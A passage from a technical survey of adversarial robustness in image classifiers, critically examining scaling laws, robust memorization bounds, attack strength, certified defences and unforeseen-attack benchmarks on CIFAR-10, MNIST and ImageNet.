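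### Measured effects of width, depth and size

Bubeck and Sellke regard the law as a firmer basis for the common finding that larger networks are more robust. Three comparisons on CIFAR-10 within the 8/255 limit, two of them from the ensemble studies, show how much more robust the larger networks were. The third column gives the factor by which the larger network reduces √(nd/p).

| Experiment | Change in the network | Reduction in √(nd/p) | Robust test accuracy |
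|---|---|---|---|
| Mądry and colleagues | Ten times wider | About 10 | 43.7% to 45.8% |
| Grefenstette and colleagues | About twice the parameters | 1.4 | 44% to 47% |
| Zhang and colleagues | From 18 to 152 layers | 2.3 | 50.95% to 52.32% |

All three larger networks did better, as the law would suggest. However, the gains do not follow the size of the reduction, and the largest change gave only two points. The experiments used different training recipes, so the rows are not strictly comparable. Gains of this size could also have a more ordinary explanation, since larger networks are usually more accurate on clean pictures too. In the experiment by Mądry and colleagues, clean accuracy rose from 79.4% to 87.3%, much more than robust accuracy.

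Wider networks can even be less robust. *Do Wider Neural Networks Really Help Adversarial Robustness?* (2021) examined training methods such as TRADES, in which a parameter sets how much robustness counts relative to clean accuracy. With this parameter fixed, wider networks were more accurate on clean pictures, but attacks changed their answers more often, which could reduce robust accuracy. Getting the full benefit of the extra width required increasing the parameter too. This is consistent with the law, which only gives a size below which a smooth fit is impossible. Above that size, training may still fail to find one.

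Theoretical evidence also suggests that size alone is not enough. Peter recounts a 2023 result by Bombari and colleagues about two simplified kinds of network. In random-feature models, where training adjusts only the last layer, the fitted model remains sensitive to its input however many parameters it has. In some models based on the neural tangent kernel, an approximation to very wide networks, about nd parameters are enough for a smooth fit.

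### Other distributions and other kinds of data

Photographs may not satisfy isoperimetry. Wu and colleagues drop the assumption and require only that the inputs lie in a bounded region. A function with Lipschitz constant L cannot vary by more than L times the width of that region, which gives a concentration inequality like the one above but without the factor d. The rest of the proof still works, and the bound becomes √(n/p) for any norm.

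For CIFAR-10, this bound requires about 50,000 parameters instead of 154 million. Wu and colleagues conclude that about as many parameters as examples may be enough for a smooth fit, and they recommend models of about that size or slightly larger. The theorem does not justify this advice. Its bound is lower because it has to hold for every bounded distribution, including those on which a smooth fit needs few parameters. On an isoperimetric distribution, a smooth fit still needs about nd parameters.

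Their other theorem holds for any number of parameters. Any function that fits noisy labels below the noise level has a Lipschitz constant of at least order n^(1/d). As the data grow, some inputs with different labels lie very close together, and a function that fits both must be steep between them. Wu and colleagues infer that very large datasets harm robustness, and suggest using fewer examples or adding artificial dimensions to the data. But with 3,072 dimensions, n^(1/d) is only 1.006 even for 300 million pictures. If the effective dimension were around 10, the value would be 7 and the effect could matter. It also depends on fitting the noise, however, which is hard with so many pictures.

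Peter keeps the original rate of √(nd/p) and relaxes four other assumptions, in a purely theoretical paper:

- Inputs may have heavier tails than a Gaussian. This covers log-concave distributions, such as the exponential, with a small loss that depends on log d.
- In a mixture, the average of the components' isoperimetry constants replaces the worst one. This helps if one class of pictures is much more varied than the others.
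- A model may have K outputs. The bound on its Lipschitz constant is then weaker by √K, about 3 for ten classes, unless the label noise is independent of the input.
- Each input may depend on the one before it, as in a Markov chain, provided that there are enough examples.

The extension to heavier tails excludes most networks of interest. It requires Q to be at most 61n, and Q is at least 3.9 times the number of parameters, so on CIFAR-10 the result covers only models with fewer than about 800,000 parameters. Peter proves that some limit of this kind is unavoidable. The other extensions make the law more general, but it still depends on fitted noise and the global Lipschitz constant, so the comparison with trained networks does not change.

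### Distance to the decision boundary

The Lipschitz constant is also a flawed measure for classifiers, because multiplying all of a network's scores by ten makes the constant ten times larger without changing any decision. *The Price of Robustness* (von Berg, Fono and colleagues, 2026) therefore replaces it with class stability, the average distance from an input to the nearest input that the classifier labels differently. This distance is much closer to what an attacker exploits.

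They consider a finite class of classifiers and let p be the logarithm of its size, which is roughly the number of parameters. If p is at least n and the inputs are isoperimetric, a classifier whose training error is clearly below the lowest true error in the class has a stability of at most order p/(n√d). High stability therefore takes at least about n√d parameters, or 2.8 million for CIFAR-10. Under mild conditions on the shape of the classes, the limit becomes √(p/(nd)), and high stability takes at least about nd parameters, as in the original law. For infinite classes, they prove a similar result about the network's lead in score divided by its Lipschitz constant.

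Von Berg and colleagues trained fully connected networks with four or eight hidden layers on MNIST and CIFAR-10, and convolutional networks on CIFAR-10. All reached at least 99% training accuracy, so they came closer to meeting the law's premise than early-stopped networks do. The researchers estimated stability by enlarging an adversarial perturbation of each image until the network's prediction changed. Stability rose with width in both kinds of network. In the fully connected networks, it also tracked test accuracy, while the usual weight norms did not.

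This is the most relevant measurement in favour of the law, because it tests an average distance on actual pictures. It supports only the direction of the effect, since von Berg and colleagues did not estimate how fast stability grows with p. Stability also levelled off in the fully connected networks on CIFAR-10, although the largest had about 36 million parameters, well below nd, where the theoretical limit is still rising. Von Berg and colleagues suggest that stability stops growing once a network approaches the best classifier of its kind. Their networks were not adversarially trained, and test accuracy on CIFAR-10 was only about 50%, so it is uncertain whether the pattern carries over to the networks on the leaderboard.

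### The link to robust generalization

Bubeck and Sellke left open how training error, the Lipschitz constant and robust test error are related. Mandal, Varadarajan and colleagues (2026), in *Does Order Matter*, claim to solve this problem. Part of their argument is short. If a model's training error is η below the noise level, its test error is still at least σ², because nobody can predict the noise in new labels. An attack of size ρ can raise the training error by at most 2Lρσ + L²ρ². The robust generalization gap, in squared error, is therefore at least

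η − 2Lρσ − L²ρ².

They also prove that, for the class of all functions with Lipschitz constant L, an adversary at most doubles the Rademacher complexity of the squared loss. They conclude that a fit required to generalize robustly still needs a Lipschitz constant of order n^(1/d).

The lower limit on the gap is correct but explains little of what happens on CIFAR-10. It can never exceed η, which is at most 0.13 when 3.3% of labels are flipped. That is the squared error of a classifier that gets about 3% of labels wrong, whereas VGG-19 had a gap of 59 percentage points. The limit also falls as the attack gets stronger, while measured gaps grow.

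Mandal and colleagues then tested the scaling on MNIST. They trained convolutional networks with 25,000 to 2.4 million parameters on 1,000 to 10,000 pictures, without an adversary, until test loss had stopped improving for ten epochs. For each of the 100 combinations they found the steepest slope between any two training pictures and fitted a power law:

L ∝ n^0.16 · p^0.03.

The bound in the universal law scales as n^0.5 · p^(−0.5). Over this range of sizes it falls almost tenfold, but the measured slope rose by about 15%. The bound by Wu and colleagues scales as n^0.1 if the effective dimension is 10. Mandal and colleagues conclude that the data agree better with this second bound, although the fit explains only 31% of the variance.

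The measurement cannot decide between the two laws, because it hardly depends on the network. The outputs were limited to between −1 and 1. If a network is confident about its training pictures, the steepest slope between two of them is therefore about 2 divided by the distance between the closest pair with different labels, whatever the network does between the pictures. That distance shrinks slowly as the dataset grows and does not change with the number of parameters. A better test would flip a known share of the labels, train networks of different widths until they fit every label, and use an attack to search for the steepest slope around each picture.

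## Whether practical networks can represent a robust classifier

The universal law of robustness concerns models that fit their training data. A network large enough for a robust fit may still fail on new pictures, possibly because no network of practical size can compute a function that is robust on those pictures, in which case better training would not help. *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness* (Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues, 2020) argued that a robust and accurate classifier exists for common image datasets, and that training methods fail to find it. *Why Robust Generalization in Deep Learning is Difficult* (Li, Jin and colleagues, 2022) replied that this classifier may be too complicated for any network of reasonable size.

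### Distances between classes in image datasets

If a picture of a frog and a picture of a ship were within 2ε of each other, an attacker could turn both into the same picture, and no classifier could label both correctly. To check for such pairs, Yang and colleagues searched for the nearest training picture of a different class to each training picture and each test picture. The table gives the smallest ℓ∞ distances they found, with pixel values between 0 and 1.

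| Dataset | ε | 2ε | Training to training | Test to training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.737 | 0.812 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.031 | 0.062 | 0.212 | 0.220 |
| SVHN | 0.031 | 0.062 | 0.094 | 0.110 |
| Restricted ImageNet | 0.005 | 0.01 | 0.180 | 0.224 |

Every distance is larger than 2ε. On CIFAR-10, any two training pictures from different classes differ by at least 54 (out of 255) in some colour value, and an attacker who alters both pictures can reduce that difference by at most 16. The SVHN figure leaves out three of the 73,257 training examples because one picture appears twice with different labels and another is very noisy. Restricted ImageNet, which contains a subset of the ImageNet classes, also has a few duplicates and noisy pictures.

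A classifier that is robust to changes smaller than r exists if any two pictures from different classes, including pictures nobody has taken yet, are at least 2r apart. This classifier measures the distance from the input to the nearest picture each class could contain, and outputs the closest class. If an attacker moves a picture of a frog by less than r, it is still less than r from a frog picture and more than r from every picture in another class, so the output stays correct.

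Nobody can build this classifier, because it requires every possible picture of a frog. With only the training pictures, it becomes a nearest-neighbour classifier, which can be wrong even without an attack. *Adversarial Feature Alignment* (2024) points out that in well-separated data, a picture can be far from every other class and still be closer to one of them than to the other pictures in its own class.

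Yang and colleagues acknowledge that their datasets are finite and that rarer images may lie closer together. They conclude only that high accuracy and robustness should be possible on these test sets. Their measurements also count against Bartoldson and colleagues' claim that perfect robustness is impossible on CIFAR-10, because the boxes of allowed changes do not overlap for any pair that Yang and colleagues compared.

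Separation alone does not determine how hard it is to learn a robust classifier. *On the Sensitivity of Adversarial Robustness to Input Data Distributions* (2019) compares versions of MNIST that have the same distances between classes. Networks were less robust on smoothed digits than on rescaled versions of the original digits. Larger distances did generally go with higher robust accuracy.

Yang and colleagues blame the training methods for the difference between what is possible and what networks achieve. The most robust networks in their experiments also had large gaps between training and test accuracy. Dropout, which switches off random units during training, narrowed these gaps for TRADES and the self-training method of Carmon and colleagues, and improved robust test accuracy.

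### Robust memorization

Li and colleagues first ask how large a network must be to withstand attack on its training set alone, a task called robust memorization. Let s be the smallest distance between two training pictures with different labels. For two classes and an attack radius ε below s/4, they prove that about Nd parameters are enough, up to logarithmic factors, where N is the number of training pictures and d the number of values in each. The network consists of local bumps:

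1. For each positive training picture, a small subnetwork computes the distance between that picture and the input. This takes about d parameters, because every coordinate matters.
2. A few more layers convert the distance into a bump, which is above 3/4 within ε of the picture and below 1/(2N) near any negative training picture.
3. The output is four times the sum of all the bumps, minus 5/2.

Within ε of a positive picture, the output is above 3 − 5/2 = 1/2. Near a negative picture, all the bumps add up to less than 1/2, so the output is below 2 − 5/2 = −1/2.

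The condition on ε excludes SVHN, where s/4 is only 0.024. Yu, Gao and Zhang (2024), in *Optimal Robust Memorization with ReLU Neural Networks*, allow any radius below s/2 and any number of classes. With the classes numbered from 1, their bump for a training picture xᵢ with label yᵢ is

Eᵢ(x) = yᵢ − yᵢ/(s − 2ε) · (total amount by which the coordinates of x lie outside the box around xᵢ).

The bump equals yᵢ inside the box. In the box around a picture with a different label, some coordinate is at least s − 2ε outside the box around xᵢ, so Eᵢ is zero or negative there. The network outputs the largest bump.

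This construction has (N − 1)(12d + 5) + 2 nonzero parameters. For CIFAR-10, that is 1.8 billion parameters in 100,001 layers. The weights grow without limit as ε approaches s/2. For two classes, Yu, Gao and Zhang give another network whose weights remain moderate, but it has more parameters by a factor of log d.

Kim, Moon and Yun (2025), in *The Cost of Robustness*, show how the required size depends on the strength of the attack. They use Euclidean distance and the ratio ρ = 2ε/s, which is 1 when the perturbation sets of two differently labelled pictures just touch. They also count weights that are zero, which raises the 2024 construction to order Nd². Up to logarithms and a term for the input layer, the following sizes are enough:

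| Ratio ρ | Sufficient number of parameters |
|---|---|
| Up to 1/(5N√d) | √N |
| From there to 1/(5√d) | N · d^(1/4) · ρ^(1/2) |
| Above 1/(5√d) | N · d² · ρ⁴ |

The first row is the size needed to fit the pictures without any robustness, so protection against very weak attacks adds almost nothing to the size. The second row allows an arbitrarily small share of the perturbations to succeed. The constructions save parameters by projecting the pictures onto m dimensions. The projection can shrink the distances between pictures by a factor of about √(m/d), while the radius of the attack stays the same. The perturbation sets remain disjoint if m is at least of order ρ²d, so a weak attack allows a narrow network. *Logarithmic Width Suffices for Robust Memorization* (Egosi, Yehudai and Shamir, 2025) used a similar projection.

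On some datasets, a network must be wide to resist a strong attack. One such dataset has one class at the origin and the other at the d points that have a single coordinate equal to 1 and the rest equal to 0. If the first layer has m units, its output does not change when the input moves in any of at least d − m independent directions. Kim, Moon and Yun show that at least one of the d data points is then within √(m/d) of a point where the layer gives the same output as at the origin. An attacker who can alter both that data point and the origin can make the layer's outputs for them identical unless m is at least ρ²d.

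For CIFAR-10, the distances measured by Yang and colleagues give a ρ of about 0.3. These are ℓ∞ distances, so they give only a rough value for the Euclidean theorem. Ignoring constants and logarithms, some datasets of this size would need at least 850,000 parameters, and 3.8 billion would be enough for any dataset of this size. Kim, Moon and Yun close the gap between these bounds when d is comparable to N or larger, but CIFAR-10 has far more images than dimensions.

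Practical networks are large enough for robust memorization, as the adversarially trained VGG-19 discussed earlier shows. *Exploring Memorization in Adversarial Training* (2021) reports that deep networks can fit adversarial examples even when the labels are random.

### Why robustness on new pictures can require exponential size

A test distribution can contain infinitely many pictures, so a network can't use a separate bump for each one. Li and colleagues prove that if the classes are separated but have no other structure, some distributions require a network exponentially large in the input dimension d even to classify unperturbed inputs accurately. Networks of practical size classify photographs well, so photographs must have more structure than separation alone. Li and colleagues therefore add the assumption that a flat boundary separates the two classes, which makes classifying unperturbed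 inputs trivial.

Their main theorem shows that robustness can still be extremely expensive. For some pairs of classes that a flat boundary separates, every ReLU network with fewer than about s^(−(d−1)/6) parameters has a robust test error above a fixed constant, however small the attack radius. The proof has four steps:

1. Place a grid of points on a flat surface, with K = 1/s positions (rounded down) along each of its d − 1 axes.
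2. Move each point slightly above or below the surface, and label it + if it is above and − if it is below. The surface itself now separates the classes perfectly.
3. Let the attacker push every point back onto the surface. A robust classifier must then give each grid position its correct label without being able to see whether the point started above or below.
4. The labels were arbitrary, so there are 2 to the power K^(d−1) ways to choose them. If networks with M parameters could handle every choice, a single larger architecture with about M³ parameters could contain them all. It would be able to label K^(d−1) points in every possible way, so its VC dimension would be at least K^(d−1).

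The VC dimension of a ReLU network grows at most about as fast as the square of its size, so M must be exponential in d. The fourth step assumes that the networks make no errors. If they may make errors on 10% of the points, then by a counting argument they can still label some half of the grid in enough ways to make the VC dimension at least 0.05 · K^(d−1).

With the CIFAR-10 values of s = 0.212 and d = 3,072, the grid has 4 positions along each axis and about 10^1849 points in total. The theorem's formula gives about 10^345 parameters, ignoring constants.

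A larger network alone would not solve this problem either. If the labels are random, a training set of 50,000 points provides no information about the labels at other positions. Once the attacker has pushed a new point onto the surface, any classifier trained on those 50,000 points can do no better than chance. The example therefore requires exponentially many training points as well as an exponentially large network.

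### Data on a low-dimensional manifold

Photographs fill only a small part of the space of all possible pictures. If k numbers are enough to describe how one picture can gradually change into another, the pictures lie on a k-dimensional manifold, and k is their intrinsic dimension. Li and colleagues cite an estimate of about 10 for MNIST, and Bubeck and Sellke cite one of about 40 for ImageNet.

For data on a sufficiently regular manifold of intrinsic dimension k, Li and colleagues prove that a network of size exp(O(k)) can have zero robust test error. They start from a smooth function based on the distances to the two classes, similar to the classifier of Yang and colleagues, and approximate it on the manifold with a ReLU network. If the approximation is close enough, the network is also robust. They also prove a lower bound on network size that is exponential in k, so a low intrinsic dimension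 reduces the exponent, but the growth is still exponential.

The notation exp(O(k)) means e^(Ck) for an unspecified constant C, and the number of parameters needed depends heavily on C. At k = 26, a value between the two estimates, C = 0.5 gives about 440,000 parameters and C = 2 gives about 4 × 10²². C = 1 gives about 2 × 10¹¹, more than 500 times as many as the largest network of Bartoldson and colleagues. A Wide ResNet-28-10, which has 36.5 million parameters, corresponds to C = 0.67. We therefore cannot tell from the summary formula whether existing networks are too small by many orders of magnitude or already large enough.

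The full theorem does not settle this either. Its upper bound is

( (1 − ρ) · s/(2√d) )^(−k̃), where k̃ is of order k log d.

For CIFAR-10, the base in the upper bound is about 1/750, so the formula would give 10⁷⁵ parameters even if k̃ were only 26. The lower bound is of order (s√(d/k))^(−k/2), which is large only if s is below √(k/d), or 0.092 for k = 26. The measured s is 0.212, which gives 0.00002 parameters. Ignoring constant factors, the two theorems therefore place the required size between about zero and 10⁷⁵ parameters.

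The upper bound also applies only to changes that keep the image on the manifold. A PGD attack can alter each colour value separately and usually produces an image that no camera would record, so the theorem does not cover it.

### Whether limited size explains the gap

Li and colleagues conjecture that robust accuracy drops on test data because of the limited expressive power of neural networks rather than the training algorithms. This would explain a large gap between robust accuracy on training and test data, since networks of practical size can robustly memorize their training set but might be unable to represent a classifier that is robust on new images.

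The main evidence against the conjecture comes from networks with the same architecture. Expressive power limits how robust the best network of a given size can be, so if one network is less robust than another of the same size, that limit cannot be the reason. The two RobustBench entries compared at the outset share an architecture but differ by 14 points in robust test accuracy, and extra data raised the robust accuracy of Gowal and colleagues' largest network by almost nine points. In both cases, the architecture could represent a more robust classifier than the weaker network.

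Accuracy has also risen without exponential growth in size. Bartoldson and colleagues' best network is only ten times the size of a Wide ResNet-28-10. Li and colleagues cite a theorem that approximating a function with only one derivative on a k-dimensional manifold to within δ takes about δ^(−k) parameters. With k = 26, halving the error would take 67 million times as many parameters. In Bartoldson and colleagues' scaling formula, halving the part of the loss due to network size takes 18 times as many. The comparison is loose, because the theorem concerns the largest error on the manifold while the formula concerns an average loss, but the networks improve with size far faster than the theorem would suggest.

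Li and colleagues' theorem allows accuracy to rise, because it implies only that some constant error remains. Their proof uses an error of 10%, and the best CIFAR-10 network in Bartoldson and colleagues' study still fails on 26% of the pictures. But the theorem is compatible with every accuracy from 0% to 90%, so it does not explain why a particular network reaches 44% or 74%.

They could also argue that shortages of data and of expressive power are related, because a more complicated classifier takes more examples to learn. *Generalizability of Neural Networks Minimizing Empirical Risk Based on Expressive Ability* (Yu, Miao and colleagues, 2025) proves a result of this kind for ordinary accuracy. For some distributions that a two-layer ReLU network of width W₀ can classify perfectly, minimizing the training loss on about d · W₀ examples does not guarantee high accuracy, no matter how wide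 the trained network is. If a robust classifier needs a much larger W₀, it may need much more data too. This would explain why extra pictures help at a fixed architecture, but the explanation would then depend on how complicated the robust classifier is, and no longer on the network being too small to represent it.

The theorem does succeed as an objection to Yang and colleagues. They inferred from the distances between classes that a robust function exists, and concluded that training methods were at fault. Li and colleagues show that this conclusion also requires that a practical network can represent such a function, because a smooth function can still be too complicated for any practical network. Yang and colleagues do support this premise with proof-of-concept networks that were both accurate and robust on some of the datasets.

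Yu, Gao and Zhang point out that the exponential result is not a generalization bound in the usual sense. Li and colleagues prove that some network has zero robust training error and that every network of practical size has substantial robust test error on some distribution. The gap between a trained network's robust training and test errors depends on which network training finds.

### Networks that generalize on clean pictures but memorize robustness

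An adversarially trained network can classify new unaltered pictures well and attacked training pictures almost perfectly, but fail on many new attacked pictures. *On the Clean Generalization and Robust Overfitting in Adversarial Training* (2023) names this combination and studies it through both the complexity of the functions involved and the features a network learns from structured data during training. It presents the combination as surprising because the network seems to memorize how to resist attacks without memorizing the unaltered pictures.

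A network of moderate size could behave this way if it combined an ordinary classifier, accurate but easy to attack, with a tall local bump around each training picture that pushes the output towards the correct label. On a new unaltered picture the bumps are negligible, so the output is that of the ordinary classifier, which is usually right. On an attacked training picture the bump overrides the ordinary classifier and corrects the output. An attacked new picture has no bump around it, so the attack can still succeed. This network needs only about Nd more parameters than the ordinary classifier, while a classifier that is robust everywhere may need exponentially many.

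Real networks only partly match this description. If all their robustness came from bumps, they would classify attacked new pictures no better than an ordinarily trained network, which gets almost none right. Rice and colleagues' CIFAR-10 network still classified about half of the attacked test pictures correctly even after robust overfitting, so much of its robustness carried over to new pictures. Memorization is also an unlikely source of robustness in most of Bartoldson and colleagues' scaling runs, because those runs used each generated picture only once.

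*Exploring Memorization in Adversarial Training* attributes robust overfitting to networks memorizing the one-hot labels of attacked pictures. These labels, which training normally uses, give the correct class a probability of 1 and every other class 0. The paper proposes a training method that reduces this overfitting. It also reports that complexity measures can hardly explain robust generalization.

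Yu, Miao and colleagues address the related question of why networks trained without an adversary are so easy to attack. Suppose that two-layer networks of width W₀ can fit the unaltered training pictures with a margin of at least c₀, but that adding suitably perturbed copies reduces the best possible average margin to a much smaller value, c₁. They prove that any wider network that minimizes the loss on the unaltered pictures then has a robust accuracy of at most 1 minus a term of order

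(c₀ − 2c₁)/(d · W₀),

apart from corrections that weaken the bound. Their interpretation is that such a network learns simple features that fit the unaltered pictures and ignores the more complicated features needed for robustness.

The weights in this theorem lie between −1 and 1, so d · W₀ is roughly the largest output that a network of width W₀ can produce. The theorem therefore guarantees a large loss of robustness only if the margin c₀ is close to that maximum. Ordinary deep networks lose nearly all their accuracy under attack, so the theorem correctly predicts a loss of robustness but probably not its size. It does not cover adversarial training, where the training loss includes the perturbed pictures.

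## Attackers in the theorems and attackers in practice

The theorems in the previous sections describe an attacker who starts from an image drawn from the same distribution as the training data, stays inside one norm ball known in advance, and always finds the worst point in it. Experimenters can only approximate this attacker, and real attackers seldom behave this way.

### Exact and approximate worst cases

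A guarantee for robust risk concerns the worst perturbation, while PGD may find a much milder one. Suppose a network's input is a single number, which the attacker may change by up to 8 units in either direction. At every training example, the correct label's score stays at +1 for changes below 7, then drops steeply, and is −1 from 7.5 onwards. A few ReLU units can compute such a function. The gradient is zero on the flat part, so a search that starts there never moves. Only one random starting point in eight lies beyond 7, so the robust training error measured with PGD is 12.5%, although the true error is 100%.

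Suppose a theorem guarantees that robust error on new data is at most the robust training error plus 5 percentage points. The exact worst-case training error gives a limit of 105%, which is true but vacuous. PGD's estimate of the training error gives 17.5%, which is false if new examples behave like the training examples. Ten random restarts for each example would raise PGD's estimate to 74%, still below the true 100%. One could instead prove a guarantee for the loss that PGD finds, but it would only cover new examples attacked in the same way.

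The measured robust generalization gap is the difference between two such underestimates, so it can be too small or too large. If PGD misses 5 points of error on the training set and 15 on the test set, the measured gap is 10 points too small.

*Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (Gilmer, Adams and colleagues, 2018) counts 18 proposed defences that later attacks showed to be weaker than reported. It recommends checking for "hardness inversion", where a defence scores better against a more powerful attacker than against a weaker one. This cannot happen if both attacks find the true worst case, because the stronger attacker can always copy the weaker one. Choosing a reliable attack is difficult because researchers present each new attack as better than its predecessors, but use different settings and amounts of computation (Cinà, Rony and colleagues, *AttackBench*,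 2024).

This problem seems to affect standard adversarial training less than many other defences, since Kim and colleagues found that PGD and AutoAttack gave almost proportional gaps for nearly all the networks they checked. Comparisons between theory and experiment are therefore probably sound for most networks trained this way, but not for every training method.

Certified methods replace the search with a calculation that never underestimates the damage. The simplest is interval arithmetic, which tracks the range of values each unit can take as the input varies within the box. If the correct class still has the highest score in the worst case, no attack in the box can succeed. But the ranges are often too wide. Suppose two hidden units always have the same value, between 0 and 1, and the output is their difference. The output is always 0, but interval arithmetic treats the units separately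 and gives a range of −1 to 1.

A robust network can therefore fail to get a certificate. To get one, engineers have to train networks whose ranges stay narrow, which usually lowers accuracy. Randomized smoothing has a different drawback, since the network must classify noisy pictures.

A successful certificate can support a useful guarantee. *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* (Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues, 2020) studied an MNIST network with a certified accuracy of 87% for ℓ∞ perturbations of up to 0.4, on pixel values from 0 to 1. If nobody used MNIST's 10,000 test images to choose the network, a standard inequality implies with 99% confidence that certified accuracy on new digits from the same source is at least 85.5%. This argument does not require measuring the network's complexity.

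### Perturbations that change the true class

Tramèr and colleagues nevertheless made the certified network fail within the 0.4 limit by altering images until people saw a different digit but the network still gave the original answer. The limit allows this because an attacker can dim a white stroke from 1 to 0.6 and paint a new one at 0.4 on the black background, making the new stroke almost as bright as the old one.

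Their automated method searches for a training picture of another class that is close to the original after small rotations and shifts, then alters the original to look more like it. They also made some changes by hand. An attack counted as successful if more than 70% of the human labellers agreed on a new class.

| Limit | Method | Pictures whose class changed for people |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | Automated | 21% |
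| 0.3 | By hand | 26% |
| 0.4 | Automated | 37% |
| 0.4 | By hand | 88% |

At the 0.4 limit, the certified network agreed with people on 60% of the automated pictures and 12% of those made by hand. A network that always kept its original, correct answer would have agreed on roughly 63% and 12%. The certified network therefore behaved almost exactly as certified, and the mistake was the threat model's assumption that the true class never changes inside the box.

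Tramèr and colleagues call a distance aligned with human judgement if every picture is closer to all pictures of its own class than to any picture of another class. With such a distance, one labelled example per class would be enough for a perfect nearest-neighbour classifier, so finding the distance is as hard as solving the classification problem. With a misaligned distance, a small ε leaves the network vulnerable to larger changes that do not affect the class, and a large ε forces it to ignore changes that do. In their MNIST experiments, more robust networks misclassified, by human judgement, more of the altered digits. Even networks trained for limits below 0.1 did worse on these digits than undefended ones.

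The distances that Yang and colleagues measured between MNIST digits are large enough for a classifier to be perfectly robust at a radius of 0.3. Such a classifier would still be wrong by human standards on many altered digits, because the distances between recorded digits do not determine how people label the pictures in between. MNIST allows unusually large perturbations, and Tramèr and colleagues expected this conflict between robustness and human judgement to appear on other datasets only once networks became more robust. Bartoldson and colleagues judged some altered CIFAR-10 pictures invalid, which suggests that the conflict has begun to appear there too.

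### Attacks outside the training ball

A network that resists perturbations within one norm ball may fail on perturbations just outside it. On CIFAR-10, the 8/255 box lets an attacker change all 3,072 colour values at once by up to 8/255 each, but excludes a larger change to any single value. A Euclidean ball of radius 1 lets an attacker change one value from 0 to 1, but not move every value by 8/255, so neither set contains the other.

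Dai, Mahloujifar and Mittal (2022), in *Formulating Robustness Against Unforeseen Attacks*, adversarially trained a ResNet-18 against pixel changes of up to 8/255, and its accuracy under that attack was 47.47%. Accuracy fell to 28.09% when the attacker could make changes of up to 12/255. With the limit kept at 8/255, it fell to 4.38% when the attacker could also use slight spatial distortions, but did not change when the attacker could also use colour shifts.

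Kang, Sun and colleagues (2019), in *Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries*, tested whether making networks more robust to the usual attacks also makes them more robust to others. They trained networks on 100 ImageNet classes and tested them against six attacks not used in training, including optimized fog, snow and elastic distortion. Their score compares a network's accuracy under each attack with that of networks trained against that attack. Ordinary training scored 14.0, and ℓ∞ training at a radius of 4/255 scored 42.3. Increasing the radius to 16/255 raised the corresponding score for ℓ∞ attacks from 72.1 to 89.1 but lowered the score for the unforeseen attacks to 37.5. At 32/255, the score for unforeseen attacks fell to 31.8. Training against Euclidean perturbations did better, reaching 50.7.

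In a later version of the paper, Kaufmann, Kang and colleagues expanded the benchmark to all of ImageNet and eight unforeseen attacks. They checked in a human study that the pictures remained recognizable. The last column of the table gives average accuracy under the eight attacks.

| Network | Training | Clean accuracy | ℓ∞ attack, 4/255 | Unforeseen attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | Ordinary | 76.1% | 0.0% | 1.6% |
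| ResNet-50 | Adversarial, ℓ∞ | 54.5% | 38.9% | 10.0% |
| ResNet-50 | Adversarial, ℓ2 | 56.1% | 34.1% | 13.9% |
| ConvNeXt-V2-large | Ordinary | 87.3% | 0.0% | 19.2% |
| ConvNeXt-base | Adversarial, ℓ∞ | 76.1% | 58.0% | 22.3% |
| ViT-base | Adversarial, ℓ∞ | 76.8% | 57.1% | 25.8% |

The three ResNet-50 networks show that robustness from adversarial training transfers to unforeseen attacks to some extent, but the better network under ℓ∞ attacks is not the better one under unforeseen attacks. The ConvNeXt-V2 network has no ℓ∞ robustness, yet it does better against unforeseen attacks than both adversarially trained ResNets. It differs from them in architecture, size and pretraining, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of adversarial training. A closer comparison is between the adversarially trained ConvNeXt-base and an ordinarily trained ConvNeXt of about the same size. The ordinarily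 trained network scored 9.7% against the unforeseen attacks, and adversarial training apparently more than doubled that score.

A theorem about one norm ball does not predict any of these rankings, because a network's robust risk within that ball does not determine how the network behaves outside it.

### A bound for unforeseen attacks

Dai and colleagues derived a bound that does connect two threat models. Let S be the set of changes used in training and T a larger set available to the real attacker. They split the network into a feature extractor h and a final classifier with Lipschitz constant K. The variation of h is the average, over pictures x, of the largest difference between its outputs on two permitted versions of the same picture:

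V(h, T) = E [ max ‖h(x₁) − h(x₂)‖ ], with x₁ and x₂ both in T(x),

where T(x) contains every version of x that the attacker may produce. If the loss changes by at most ρ per unit change in the network's output, then

R_T(f) − R_S(f) ≤ ρ · K · V(h, T),

where R_T and R_S are the robust risks under the two threat models.

The proof compares the worst version of each picture in T with the worst version in S. Both lie in T, so their features differ by at most the largest feature difference within T, and their losses differ by at most ρK times that. Averaging over pictures gives the bound.

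The right-hand side is the same whether S is almost as large as T or contains only the unaltered picture, so the bound does not improve when the training attack is closer to the real one. The bound also depends on T, which the defender does not know.

To avoid this second problem, Dai and colleagues assume that an expansion function exists, which is an increasing function s such that V(h, T) is at most s(V(h, S)) for every feature extractor h in the class. If the extractor is linear and T is a ball twice as wide as S, the variation doubles, so s(v) = 2v works. They prove that a linear expansion function also exists for unions of different norm balls if the extractor is linear and does not stretch some directions much more than others.

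Deep networks can violate the assumption. A ReLU network can be constant within the training box around every picture and change steeply just outside it, so its variation is zero on S and large on T. No expansion function can cover all such networks. Dai and colleagues measured variation in 315 saved ResNet-18 models for each of two training attacks, and a straight line with a fairly small slope bounded the variation on T in all four pairs of threat models they tested. This result is encouraging for networks that adversarial training produces, but it does not establish that the assumption holds for new ones.

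The bound suggests adding the variation on S, multiplied by a constant λ, to the training loss. The table gives the CIFAR-10 results. In the last column, the attacker may choose for each picture among the training attack, larger ℓ∞ and Euclidean perturbations, spatial distortions and colour shifts.

| Network and training attack | Extra term | Clean accuracy | Training attack | All attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
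| ResNet-18, ℓ2 | No | 88.49% | 66.65% | 0.33% |
| ResNet-18, ℓ2 | Yes | 85.21% | 67.38% | 11.77% |
| ResNet-18, ℓ∞ | No | 82.83% | 47.47% | 2.48% |
| ResNet-18, ℓ∞ | Yes | 72.91% | 48.84% | 12.59% |
| Wide ResNet-28-10, ℓ∞ | No | 85.93% | 49.86% | 1.10% |
| Wide ResNet-28-10, ℓ∞ | Yes | 72.73% | 49.94% | 14.72% |

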